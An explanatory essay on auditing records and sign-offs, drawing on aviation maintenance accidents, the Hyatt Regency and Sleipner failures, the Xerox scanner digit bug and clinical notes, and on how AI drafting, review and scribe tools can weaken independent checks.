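Evidence suggests that the system usually worked. Boeing found 62 earlier occasions since 2018 on which staff had documented opening or removing a plug, and every one had a removal record. The inspections after the accident are better evidence, because a search of the records cannot find an opening that nobody recorded. The FAA's order covered 171 aircraft, and inspectors found the bolts in place on every other aircraft they examined. The trigger probably failed very seldom, and it failed when a rare task fell to people who did not normally do it, so an auditor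 who watches a routine week may see no failures.

Boeing has since revised the procedure, and its software now lets only people with extra training start a removal record. This should improve the records, but it could also mean fewer are created if nobody with the training is on shift. Boeing and Spirit have also designed safeguards that don't depend on paperwork. Cords leave the removed bolts hanging in plain view, and catches prevent workers from installing the cabin wall unless the plug is secure. In May 2025, Boeing expected to fit these to new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified them.

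### How maintenance sign-offs work

After delivery, an airline or repair company takes over the records. A planner issues a task card listing the steps of a job, and mechanics sign or stamp each step as they finish it. When the work is complete, an authorised person signs an entry that returns the aircraft to service. In the United States, the basic maintenance entry must describe the work and give the completion date and the name of whoever did it. The signature approves the aircraft for return to service only for that work. The signer of an airline's release also certifies that the work followed the airline's manual and that an authorised person carried out every required inspection.

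Airlines must also keep a list of required inspection items. These are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts, such as adjusting the cables that move the control surfaces. Mechanics may not carry out the required inspection of their own work. The rule covers only the listed jobs, so much ordinary work needs only one person's signature. The regulations set a minimum for the list, and each airline decides what else to include.

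Part-145, the European Union's rules for maintenance organisations, similarly requires a way of catching errors after any critical maintenance task. A task is critical if it involves assembling or disturbing a part or system and a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The usual method is an independent inspection by a qualified person who took no part in the work. The official guidance also allows the person who did the work to reinspect it if unforeseen circumstances leave nobody else available. Authorised certifying staff then issue a certificate of release to service, the European counterpart of the return-to-service entry.

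The table applies the audit's questions to the main records in a hangar.

| Record | What should prompt someone to create it | What it sets in motion | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task card | A scheduled job or a reported defect | Mechanics do the steps and sign for them | Nobody can see which steps are half finished |
| Shift handover form | Unfinished work at the end of a shift | The next shift completes the work | The next shift may assume that nobody has touched the part |
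| Required inspection entry | Work on a listed item | A second person examines the work | The aircraft flies on the mechanic's word alone |
| Release to service | Completion of all the work | The aircraft goes back into use | The aircraft stays on the ground |

If the release is missing, people notice within hours because a flight cannot leave. Leaving out any of the other three records removes a reason to stop, so the work goes faster and nobody downstream complains. An auditor should spend most of the available time on records like these three.

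### Continental Express Flight 2574: a handover nobody received

On 11 September 1991, an Embraer 120 broke up in the air over Texas after the front edge of the left half of its tailplane tore off. All 14 people on board died. The night before, someone had removed the 47 screws along the top of that edge, and nobody had put them back. The NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992) follows the handover between two shifts almost minute by minute.

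The airline had scheduled new de-icing boots, the rubber strips that break ice off the front edge of the tailplane, for both sides. The job was assigned to the night shift, but an evening supervisor decided to start it early. Two mechanics began on the right side. An evening inspector volunteered to help, and removed the upper screws on the right and then on the left. The lower screws still held the left front edge in place, and the tailplane was 20 feet above the ground, so nobody on the ground could see that the upper screws were missing. The night shift replaced the right boot and postponed the left one to another night.

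The airline's manual provided several ways of passing on unfinished work, and each of them failed:

- Mechanics were supposed to note unfinished work on the back of the task cards. The evening supervisor had not handed out the cards, because they were in the night shift's package.
- Inspectors had a handover sheet. The night inspector arrived early and read it at about 22:05. The evening inspector wrote his entry at 22:30 and went home.
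- Mechanics were supposed to brief their supervisor. One of them briefed the wrong evening supervisor, who sent him to find a night mechanic. That mechanic did not end up working on the aircraft.
- Outgoing supervisors were supposed to brief incoming ones. The supervisor responsible for the aircraft left without doing so, and the other one had already told the night shift that nobody had started on the left side.

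The late entry on the inspectors' sheet would have been a weak warning anyway. It read "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots" and didn't mention the screws or which side still needed work. A night inspector who read it might have asked about the job, but he would have had to guess that there was a reason to ask. The most informative trace was a bag of screws, which the evening inspector said he had left on the lifting platform and one night mechanic remembered seeing.

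Much of this happened because the evening supervisor, trying to give the night shift a head start, began the work before anyone had opened the records for it. The cards would have worked if the night shift had done the whole job, as planned. An auditor who traces a record should therefore ask what happens when people start early, help a colleague or stop halfway.

A required inspection might have been the last defence. "Stabilizers" appeared on the airline's list of required inspection items, and someone had circled "Yes" in the inspection box on the task cards. The airline's managers and inspectors nevertheless regarded the boot and the front edge as a separate assembly that was not on the list. The manufacturer disagreed, and the NTSB concluded that changing a boot should have counted as a required inspection item because it involved removing the front edge. The night inspector had signed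 for the new right-hand boot after only a cursory walk around the tail.

Whether a proper inspection would have saved the aircraft is less certain. The inspector thought all the night's work was on the right side, where he had climbed up to help, and in the dark he had not noticed the empty holes on the left. A thorough inspection would have given him a better chance of seeing them, but there was no record that would have led him to check the left side.

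The investigators considered the manual adequate and mostly blamed people's failure to follow it. One board member, John Lauber, dissented. He argued that senior management had also caused the accident by allowing such departures to become normal and by leaving the posts of lead mechanic and lead inspector empty. His view is more useful for an audit. The manual's four routes for the same message look like ample protection, but only observation in the hangar could have shown whether people used any of them.

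### Air Midwest Flight 5481: an entry that covered too much

On 8 January 2003, a Beech 1900D flown by the regional airline Air Midwest pitched up steeply after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed, killing all 21 people on board. Unlike the important records in the Continental Express case, which came late or stayed in their package, the Air Midwest records were complete and on time, but they described more work than the mechanic had done.

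The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff, Air Midwest Flight 5481* (2004) attributes the accident to a combination of two faults. The aircraft's weight was too far back, and mechanics had wrongly adjusted the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. The elevator should have moved 14 or 15 degrees in the nose-down direction, but after the adjustment it moved only about 7, so the pilots could not push the nose down far enough.

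Two nights earlier, at a maintenance station in Huntington, West Virginia, a mechanic learning the task under a quality inspector's supervision had found the elevator cables too slack. The task card required him to check the tension, but the aircraft's manual had no separate procedure for adjusting it, only a long one for setting up the whole elevator control system. The mechanic and the inspector discussed which steps they could leave out, and the inspector allowed him to adjust only the tension.

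The finished form bore both men's stamps, including the one for the required inspection. The entry recorded that the mechanic had adjusted the tension following the manual's section on the whole procedure, and that a check of the elevator's operation had been normal. Anyone who read the form later would have assumed that he had followed the section in full. The station's training records also credited him with the complete tail inspection, although he said that he had not done one of its three checks that night.

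The paperwork did trigger an inspection, but the inspector had already helped decide what to skip. His stamp satisfied the wording of the rule because he had not turned the adjusters himself, but he was unlikely to question a decision he had just approved. The calculation later in the audit addresses how much such dependence between a worker and an inspector weakens a check.

The aircraft made nine flights with the faulty elevator before the one that crashed, and pilots on several of them noticed nothing unusual. Continental Express's aircraft had also completed a flight that morning without its 47 screws, but at a lower speed and with a load on the tail at least 30 per cent lower than when it broke up. A successful flight after maintenance is therefore weak evidence that the maintenance was sound.

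In a letter about the accident, the NTSB mentioned a Colgan Air crash in August 2003. Before that crash, too, mechanics had skipped a step in the manual for the same type of aircraft. When experienced people keep skipping steps, the instructions may not fit the job. The Huntington task card called for a small adjustment but the manual described only a large one, much as Boeing's staff needed a quick answer but had a 50-page procedure.

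### Tracing a record in practice

Auditors are unlikely to find missing records by reviewing the records that exist. After the Continental Express crash, an FAA team inspected the airline's maintenance and reported very few safety deficiencies, but did not identify the problem with shift handovers. The NTSB suggested a more demanding method, in which inspectors pick unfinished jobs at random, follow each job's paperwork from beginning to end, look at the aircraft itself and watch the handovers on every shift.

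An auditor can trace the links between records and actions in both directions. Working forwards, she takes a record and asks who or what responds to it, how quickly, and whether the response depends on the whole record or on a single box, code or phrase. Working backwards, she starts from an action that protects people, such as an inspection, and asks what makes it happen. If it happens because one employee usually remembers to do it, the official trigger may have no effect, and the action could be missed when that employee is on holiday.

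The most valuable comparison is between records and other evidence that the event took place. A repair shop could compare removal records with withdrawals of special tools, orders for new bolts and seals, photographs, and messages between shifts. For example, a shop's tool store might lend out the equipment for opening a certain panel 40 times in a year, while the shop has only 37 removal records for that panel (these figures are invented). The three loans without a record may be innocent, because someone might have borrowed the tool and not used it, but they are the first cases to investigate. They also give a rough upper limit on how often this trigger fails, provided that nobody opens the panel without the tool.

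For each trigger record, the auditor should write down at least these points:

- the event that should cause someone to create the record, described in physical terms such as "someone removes a bolt"
- the person who decides whether the event counts, and the instructions that person uses
- the exact part of the record that sets off the next action
- the action itself, and who carries it out
- how anyone would find out that the record was missing

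The last point often has no answer, as at Renton, where people discovered that the removal record was missing only because the plug fell off. A record like that needs another safeguard before anyone changes how people produce it.

### What AI changes in maintenance records

The aviation products described earlier mostly read and sort records that mechanics have already written, and Airbus's agreement with Mistral only set out intended uses. Product announcements don't show what happens in a hangar, so an auditor should ask the airline or repair shop which tools its staff use, on which records, and whether the output goes into the official record. Both American and European rules reserve the release for an authorised person, so approval by a machine remains a proposal.

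Each use of AI affects triggers differently. A tool that searches manuals can help a mechanic who would otherwise give up on a 50-page procedure, but it may return only the passage that answers the question. A mechanic at Huntington who asked such a tool how to tighten an elevator cable could have received the right tension but none of the surrounding steps. The airline should test whether the tool also shows the steps that must follow.

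A tool that checks records for gaps would catch missing signatures and dates, but it would have passed the plan for the Boeing fuselage, as the inspector did, because every step had a stamp. A tool that could also read the factory's messages might have connected the entry about a mechanic opening the door plug with the missing removal record and alerted someone while the plug was still open. This possibility is a strong argument for using AI to look for missing records as well as to tidy up existing ones.

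Drafting is the riskiest use, because the wording or classification of an entry can decide whether anything happens next. The following example is hypothetical. A mechanic at an airline replaces a de-icing boot on the left side of a tailplane. He tells an AI tool: "Took the leading edge off, swapped the boot, put it all back." The tool drafts this entry:

> Replaced left horizontal stabiliser de-icing boot in accordance with the maintenance manual. Installation checked, no defects found.

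The tool files the job under "de-icing system, routine replacement". The airline's planning software calls for a required inspection whenever a job carries the code for "stabiliser structure, removed and refitted". This job doesn't, so no inspector comes. The mechanic reads the draft and signs it, since he did replace the boot and check it. A later audit finds a complete, legible entry with a valid signature. But the tool has removed the words from the mechanic's clumsy sentence that showed the job needed an inspection, "took the leading edge off".

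A person could make the same mistake. Continental Express's staff classified this job in much the same way without a computer. But people at different stations tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may correct them. A tool that misclassifies a job will probably do so every time, at every station that uses it.

A tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the entries that should trigger a required inspection. Suppose an airline makes 10,000 entries a year, 100 of which should trigger an inspection, and the tool classifies 99.5 per cent of all entries correctly. If 20 of its 50 errors fall among those 100 entries, the airline loses a fifth of its required inspections. The same can happen with any rare trigger, so the airline should ask for separate results on the entries that should trigger inspections.

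The airline can run an inexpensive test using past jobs that led to an inspection. It gives the tool the mechanics' original words and counts how many of the tool's drafts would still have led to one. The test should also include jobs that mechanics misclassified and someone later corrected, since the tool may do better than people on those. The airline should explain every inspection the drafts would have failed to trigger before it puts the tool into use.

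The airline can also decide whether to call the inspector without relying on the drafted text. Before the tool writes anything, the mechanic could answer a fixed question: "Did you remove, loosen or open anything that someone had already inspected?" A yes would trigger a call to the inspector, whatever the tool then wrote about the job. Mechanics will sometimes give the wrong answer, but the question is about something they did a few minutes earlier, and they can answer it without reading 50 pages.

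## Testing whether a signature stands for a separate check: engineering design and software

A record can trigger every inspection it should and still protect nobody if its signers never examine the work. The third step of the audit is to find out, for each signature, what the signer did before signing, what information they had, and whether they could have reached a different conclusion from the person whose work they approved.

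The answer to the last of these questions shows whether the signature stands for an independent check, meaning one that is equally likely to fail whether or not the earlier person or check failed. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Two engineers who start from the same wrong figure will agree, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

### Four things a signature can mean

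| What the signer did | What this can reveal | What it will probably miss | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the calculation by another method | Wrong results and wrong assumptions | Errors in data that both methods use | A second set of working |
| Read for plausibility | Results that look odd to an experienced person | Errors that produce an ordinary-looking result | Queries and marks on the document |
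| Confirmed that people followed the procedure | Missing steps and missing signatures | Steps that someone did badly | A completed list |
| Accepted responsibility | Nothing directly | Everything, unless the signer also did one of the other three | The signature |

A careful engineer may do all four before signing, but the signature looks the same if she did only the last. The law often specifies who is responsible but not what that person must do. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes engineers personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal, and requires them to seal all final documents that they prepare or whose preparation they personally supervise.

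A dispute over that section shows that responsibility for plans can be a separate issue from their technical quality. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer had taken over another professional's plans, reviewed and modified them, and sealed every page. Nobody argued that the finished plans were substandard, but in 2003 the state board sought to discipline him based on its reading of the rule on seals.

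In other cases, an engineer's approval confirms only that drawings match an existing design. An older fire sprinkler rule, published by the Missouri Secretary of State, required the design engineer to approve shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator makes the parts, for compliance with the design. A reviewer could meet that requirement by confirming that the drawings matched the design, even if the design was wrong.

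### The Hyatt Regency walkways: three stamps and no calculation

During a dance on 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, published the official account, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, in 1982.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, on steel rods fixed to the roof. At each support, the rod passed through a hollow steel beam under the walkway, and a nut below the beam held the beam up. The original drawings showed one long rod at each support, running from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. Each walkway would have rested on its own nuts.

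The steel fabricator's shop drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, which avoided cutting a screw thread along the whole length. The upper rod held the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod hung from that beam and held the second-floor one. The roof still carried the same total weight, but the nuts under the fourth-floor beams now had to support both walkways.

The bureau's figures are in kips, and one kip is 1,000 pounds of force.

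| Each fourth-floor connection | One long rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load to design for | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average breaking strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |

On the evening of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 21.4 kips, nearly all of it the weight of the walkways. The original arrangement would have held that evening's crowd, but it had only about 60 per cent of the strength expected under the code, which is the design load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.67. A reviewer who compared the shop drawings with the original drawings could therefore have found the change, but finding the earlier weakness as well required calculating the strength of the connection.

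Stamps on the Hyatt Regency shop drawings show that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all reviewed them. According to The Engineer's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* (2006), the structural engineers received 42 drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them, stamped, ten days later. A state hearing found that the engineers had not even spot-checked the walkway connection and had relied too heavily on the fabricator.

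The fabricator's side relied on the engineers. Bernhardt's *Structural Failures* (2016) explains that fabricators in Kansas City customarily designed ordinary steel connections themselves. This connection was not ordinary, and the fabricator had passed its unfinished drawings to an outside firm. That firm saw the connection on the drawings, found no note asking for a design check, and assumed that someone had already designed it. Doctors and pharmacists at Koppel's hospital could likewise have assumed that someone else had already checked for allergies.

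Accounts conflict on how the engineers came to accept the two rods. The fabricator testified that it had telephoned for approval, and the engineers denied receiving the call. In Bernhardt's version, the project manager approved the change conditionally and asked for a formal request, which never came. The National Bureau of Standards tried and failed to get the original design calculations and any change orders through the mayor's office.

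People came close to the problem several times:

- A technician reviewing the shop drawings asked about the strength of the steel in the rods. The project manager answered from memory. The technician was right to ask, because the rods were also too weak for the code.
- Part of the lobby roof fell during construction in October 1979. The engineers promised to check every steel connection in the structure, and their review raised the question about the rods again, but nobody followed it up.
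- Later that month, the architect's log recorded that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the connections in the lobby.
- The city's building office had reviewed the walkways in 1978 and filled six pages with handwritten notes, all about how long the steel would survive a fire. As a result, the builders boxed the steel in with gypsum board.

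The city's review of the walkways concerned fire. It was careful and it changed the design, and anyone reading the file would have found good evidence that an official had examined the walkways. An auditor should write down the question each reviewer was trying to answer, since "reviewed the walkway" could describe a fire review or a full calculation of the walkway's strength.

Two of the engineers later lost their Missouri licences. Their signatures made them answerable, but they still did not check the connection, partly because they seem to have believed that was the fabricator's job.

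### Sleipner A: a hand check that followed the computer's list

The designers of the Sleipner A gas platform did a huge number of calculations, and engineers checked some of them by hand. The platform's concrete base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps between them that filled with water. On 23 August 1991, as builders lowered the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck, the wall of one of these gaps failed. The base sank within 18 minutes and broke up. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

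The design firm hired researchers at the University of Toronto to study the failure. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that software checked several thousand places on the structure against several hundred combinations of load, then identified the critical places, which engineers could check by hand. At the ends of the triangular walls, the software underestimated the shear, the force tending to make one part of the wall slide past the next, and overestimated how much shear the wall could resist. It therefore did not include the weakest part of the structure among the places to check.

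The engineers' check was not independent of the computer model, even though they used a different method, calculating by hand, because the software chose the places they checked. As a result, the error that made the wall look safe also kept them from examining it. The check would have been independent if the engineers had chosen the places themselves.

The missing calculation was short. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, treats the wall as a beam under even water pressure. In the exercise's simplified dimensions, the wall spans 5 metres, so by symmetry each end carries the pressure on 2.5 metres of it. At a depth of 70 metres, water presses with about 700 kilonewtons on each square metre. Each end must then resist roughly 2.5 × 700, or 1,750 kilonewtons, for every metre of the wall's height.

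*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that the state oil company's investigators found the computer analysis gave only 53 per cent of the correct shear. In this example, it would have shown about 930 kilonewtons instead of 1,750. A hand calculation would have shown an engineer the gap in minutes, but NAFEMS concludes that the original engineers apparently didn't do one.

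The hand check would have exposed the wrong force, but it might not have saved the platform. The wall had to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed before 105 metres. It failed at about 65. The formula in the designers' concrete code gave a failure depth of 120 metres, so an engineer who had the right force but trusted the formula could still have passed the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that the joint needed a separate analysis even with correct forces. The best argument for the hand check is that an engineer who found the computer's force wrong by almost half would have had good reason to re-examine all its other results.

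The Sleipner project had expensive and very formal quality assurance, which missed the errors. Statoil said that the internal controls of the contractor and a subcontractor should have revealed them, and criticised the design work for including few independent evaluations of the computer's results. Formal quality assurance can confirm that staff ran the approved software and filed the output, but on Sleipner they could have done both correctly and still had the wrong answer.

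Engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, because correcting the software would have taken too long and each day without the platform cost perhaps a million dollars in lost production. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. The new platform worked, which weakens the common objection that a complex design leaves no time for simple checks.

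Like the Sleipner software, many AI tools read everything and pass the doubtful cases to a person. If staff look only at those cases, they can correct the tool's false alarms but will never see the errors it missed. Staff should also check some cases the tool marked as safe, including a random sample and some that an experienced person picks as dangerous before seeing the tool's results.

### The scanner that changed digits

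A reviewer needs access to a document's source to check one against the other. In July 2013, people scanning a building plan noticed that one room was labelled as 22 square metres in the scan and a much larger room next to it as 14. The original plan had the right figures. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes how he traced the errors to the scanner.

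To save space, the machine cut the image of a page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored one from each group to use in place of the rest. When it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, the scan showed a sharp 8 where the page had a 6. A reader who saw a blurred digit would have known to check the original, but these digits looked perfect. In a table of costs, 65 became 85, and people noticed only because the costs should have risen down the column.

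Xerox's support staff did not know this could happen. A vice-president then told Kriesel that the company did know, and that its roughly 300-page manuals mentioned it. Xerox at first said its factory settings were safe. Kriesel reproduced the fault with those settings, and the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug affecting hundreds of thousands of machines. In a statement on 13 August, Xerox (2013) promised a patch to make substitution impossible in every mode, while maintaining that it was unlikely in normal office documents at the factory settings. TechCentral.ie's *Xerox releases patch for scanning error issue* adds that ordinary copying, printing and faxing were not affected, so the danger lay in scanned files.

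Offices often scan documents so they can throw the paper away. Once the paper is gone, nobody can prove which digit was on the page, because the file contains only the reused patch, not the one it replaced. A lossless form of the same technique also stores the differences, but Xerox's machines left them out. A reader may notice that a column no longer adds up but can't always tell which figure is wrong. A second signature on the scan would not help, since both signers would read the same sharp 8.

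Even with the paper available, scanning it twice might not reveal the fault. One of the scanner models that Kriesel tested made the same substitutions every time, so two scans would have agreed. Another made different ones on each run, so a second scan would have revealed the fault. Whether a repeated check is independent can depend on details that the person signing has no way to know.

The PDF Association's *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally significant content* reports that Germany's federal office for IT security, the BSI, responded by banning compression that matches and substitutes patterns, along with a related method, soft pattern matching. The ban is part of the BSI's rules for offices that replace paper with scans, and it applied to federal agencies from March 2015. The 2017 version of the rules keeps the ban on the grounds that, even with a correct implementation,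 nobody can be certain that the scan matches the original.

The same rules forbid destroying originals before the quality check is complete. This protects the office only if somebody compares the content of the copies with the originals. For ordinary documents in large volumes, the rules let staff check only samples. The faults to look for include missing pages, poor legibility and damaged files. A page with a swapped digit would pass all three checks. An office that relies on the figures should compare some of them with the paper before shredding it.

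The same precaution applies to AI writing tools. In the de-icing example, only the mechanic's own words showed that he had removed the leading edge. Organisations should keep the original dictation, readings or notes at least until someone has compared them with the draft. If privacy rules require early deletion, someone has to make the comparison before the records are deleted.

### Code review when AI is on both sides

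Many software teams require code review, in which a colleague must read and approve a change before it goes into use. Its stated purpose is usually to find defects, but a good reviewer also notices when the program already has a function that does the job, or when the change solves a different problem from the one the user reported. The reviewer also learns how the new code works, which matters if the program fails while its author is away.

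An approval in code review can have any of the four meanings in the table. The reviewer may have run the program on her own test cases, read the changed lines, seen that the automated tests passed, or only clicked the button so the release could go out. The system records the same approval in each case.

AI can now write the code, write the tests and review the result. In an invented example, a hospital asks for software that warns when a prescription exceeds a drug's maximum dose. The request doesn't specify whether the maximum applies to a single dose or a whole day. The AI tool treats it as a single-dose limit and writes the code on that basis, then writes 30 tests, which all pass. A second AI tool receives the code and the first tool's summary, "warns when a dose exceeds the maximum", and reports that they match. A manager sees the passed tests and the favourable review, and approves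 the software. It will accept a prescription for a tablet eight times a day if each dose is safe, even when the total exceeds the daily maximum. A pharmacist asked to review the software would probably have asked which maximum the developers meant.

The hospital appears to have three checks, but all of them depend on one reading of the request. Using a model from another company for the review might help with errors that come from the first model's training. It would do less about the ambiguous request, since the second tool would still be working from the first tool's summary. The team can reduce the dependence by changing what each reviewer sees:

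- The reviewer receives the user's original request, without the author's explanation of the change.
- Someone who knows the work writes down several cases and their correct results before anyone, or any tool, has written the code.
- The human reviewer reads the code before seeing the AI's comments, at least for changes that could hurt someone.

An AI tool can review every line of every change at any hour, and it may recognise a security flaw that nobody on the team has met before, so it is a valuable addition to human review. If it replaces human review, the team may catch as many defects as before, but no colleague will have read the code. One remedy is to have a developer other than the one who requested the change explain how it works before release, so that the team finds out in time if nobody can.

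### Examining a signature

An auditor can start with about a dozen recent sign-offs of one kind, including a few on unusual jobs. The signer goes through each with the documents in front of them. As on the hospital ward, the questions should be about the particular case:

- Which documents did you have open, and who had prepared them?
- Did you work anything out for yourself? Where is the working?
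- Which parts did you leave to somebody else, and does that person know?
- What would have made you refuse?
- When did you last refuse, and what happened?

The auditor asks both sides the third question. At the Hyatt, the answers would have shown that the engineers and the fabricator each thought the other was responsible for the connection.

Evidence for the answers can include separate calculations, marked-up drawings, rejected versions and the times in the system's log. Someone who approved a 900-line change 40 seconds after receiving it did not read it. A long interval is weaker evidence of whether someone read the document, because it may have been sitting in a queue. A reviewer who has never refused anything may be receiving excellent work or may have no real power to refuse, and the signature alone cannot show which.

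Suppose an engineering firm wants AI to review its shop drawings and counts the present review as a check of the design. The auditor examines 12 stamped drawings. For nine of them, the reviewer compared the dimensions with the original drawings. For two, she also questioned something that looked odd. She recalculated a connection for only one, because she remembered a similar one that had given trouble. (These figures are also invented.)

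The AI tool could probably take over the comparison of dimensions, and may do it more thoroughly. It should not take over raising queries like the two here until the firm has tried it on those drawings and others like them. The one recalculation shows that the firm has been relying on a check its reviewer seldom makes. Before automating anything, the firm needs to decide who calculates the strength of each connection and have that person sign for the calculation separately.

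## Finding out what authors notice while writing: clinical notes

A doctor who writes up a visit sees all the facts of the case together, sometimes for the first time. If she notices a problem, it is often a question she forgot to ask. The fourth step of the audit is to find out whether writing a document changes what its author thinks or does next. A map of the document's readers won't show this, because the author notices the problem herself.

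In an invented case, a woman tells her doctor that she has been tired for two months and takes ibuprofen for her knee. Last week's blood test shows slight anaemia, and the doctor decides to repeat it in three months. That evening, as she types the tiredness, the ibuprofen and the anaemia one after another, the doctor remembers that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed and realises that she never asked about bleeding. She rings the patient. An AI scribe could have recorded all three facts accurately, each under its proper heading, along with the plan to repeat the test. The doctor might have seen the connection when she read the draft, or she might have signed it without noticing.

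The claim that writing protects patients rests on four premises:

1. Writing a note forces the author to select facts and put them in order.
2. Selecting and ordering exposes gaps and contradictions.
3. Some of these discoveries change the patient's care.
4. Reading and approving a finished draft does not expose the same gaps.

Automation removes a safety function only if all four conditions are true. The evidence is good for the first two, weaker for the third and very weak for the fourth.

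### Lawrence Weed and the problem list

American hospital records once kept nurses' notes, doctors' notes and laboratory reports in separate places. The physician Lawrence Weed wanted doctors to organise the record around the patient's problems instead. In *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (1968), he presented a more organised record as one remedy for the frustrations of medical work. He objected to doctors who dealt with the acute problem, dashed off a note and neglected everything else. According to Takeda's *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968*, Weed did not accept lack of time as an excuse.

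Froom (1977), in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care, Part 6*, sets out the rules of Weed's system. The doctor lists every problem, including social ones, and describes each only as far as she understands it. Abdominal pain stays on the list as "abdominal pain" until an examination shows an ulcer, even if she already suspects one. Each problem gets its own plan. Later notes carry the problem's number and separate what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, how she interprets it and what she will do. A doctor who follows these rules can see at once when a problem has no plan or when the patient takes a drug for no listed problem.

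Medical schools adopted the system quickly, and 82 per cent of those in a 1972 survey taught it. Froom could find only two studies that compared it with traditional records, and neither showed an advantage. One compared how doctors at a single hospital managed anaemia in the year before the change and four months after it, and found no appreciable difference in care. In the other, readers answered ten factual questions from each kind of record, and were equally fast and accurate with both. The anaemia study was a weak test because the hospital had probably not put the whole system into practice. Both studies also compared two ways of arranging notes that doctors had written, so they can't show what happens when doctors stop writing them.

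Weed's group later built a computer system in which staff could enter about 99 per cent of the data by touching choices on a screen. He seems to have valued sorting problems more than writing sentences. An auditor should likewise look for where the author has to choose or connect something, which may take up two lines of a three-page note.

### Watching trainees write

The best direct evidence comes from watching people at work. *Documentation as composing* (Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt, 2022) followed 21 medical students and doctors in training for more than 110 hours at two Canadian hospitals. One student realised while writing up her findings that she had not done a full neurological examination and would have to go back. A first-year doctor copying out a list of nine drugs stopped after the seventh, wondered aloud why the patient was taking one of them, and went to look for the answer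 in another doctor's note.

These scenes support the premise that writing exposes gaps, and they show that people sometimes act on what they find. The researchers did not count how often this happened or whether patients did better. Reading also exposed gaps in some cases. Two more senior trainees noticed that a patient needed further tests while they were looking through existing records, and ordered them without writing a note. Another read a student's chart, found a heart condition that the student had missed, and sent him back to the patient. This catch by a second reader belongs on the map from the first step of the audit.

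Not everyone used writing to think. Some of the least experienced trainees put something in every section of the note without trying to make sense of the whole. The more experienced ones needed to write less. One third-year doctor estimated that he had written out every case in full at the start of his training and 20 to 30 per cent by the end of the first year. He now did so for 1 or 2 per cent, mostly complicated ones. But he and his colleagues still dictated their notes, so they had to choose the facts and put them in order. An AI scribe takes over that work as well as the typing.

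### Approving a draft instead of writing one

Psychiatry provides some of the clearest examples of what a reviewer might overlook. *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* (Roth and Ayers, 2026) describes a psychiatrist who deliberately writes "cluster B traits", a loose term for a group of personality features, because she is not ready to record a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. If the scribe's draft contains the firmer diagnosis, nothing in the text marks it as a mistake, so she will correct it only if she remembers a decision she never spoke aloud. A scribe also works from what people said, while a psychiatrist writes down what she considered too. If nobody mentioned suicide during the visit, the draft will probably leave it out, and she has to notice the omission.

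Roth and Ayers are most concerned that a doctor who reads the software's assessment before settling on her own will start from the software's view of the case. They call this an inference and point out that nobody has tested it in AI-assisted psychiatric notes.

Voigt (2026) goes further in *The AI scribe and the disappearing hand* and argues that composing and reviewing are different mental acts and that a polished draft encourages agreement. The essay is a medical student's reflection on Heidegger's philosophy of handwriting and contains no measurements. The difference between composing and reviewing must also depend on how much of the draft the doctor keeps. In *Clinician as editor*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) expect that clinicians will often rewrite the assessment and plan. A doctor who does so still composes the part of the note that contains most of the reasoning.

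Nobody appears to have published a comparison of doctors with and without an AI scribe on their diagnoses, treatment plans or tested memory of patients. In June 2026, Chen, Leung and Bajra noted in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* that evaluations of the scribes had concentrated on note quality, productivity, burnout and satisfaction.

The closest thing to an experiment took place at Yale. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (2026), all 104 first-year medical students wrote a note on a simulated patient. Then 47 of them received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and revised their own. Raters who did not know which version they were reading scored both out of 100. The average assessment score fell from 79.3 to 78.7 and the average plan score from 81.9 to 76.6, but either change could easily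 be due to chance. The clearest drop was in the score for the patient's main complaint, where students were supposed to state how long the symptoms had lasted. Only eight of the 47 AI notes gave the duration in that section, and some students seem to have copied the omission.

The Yale students had done their own thinking before they saw the draft, and the researchers suggest this may have protected them. Doctors normally see the draft first, so the study is encouraging about one way of using a scribe but is little help in judging the usual way. Another limitation is that the researchers scored the notes, and a student could forget to ask an important question and still write a good note.

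The only evidence on memory is doctors' own reports, and these conflict. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used scribes, and watched five of them with patients. Five of the 17 said they remembered patients less well. One could normally get the whole picture from her last note within 15 seconds, but not from the scribe's notes. She had also lost a warning sign she used to get while typing, when she would sometimes wonder why a note looked so short and realise, with the patient still in the room, that she had forgotten a group of questions.

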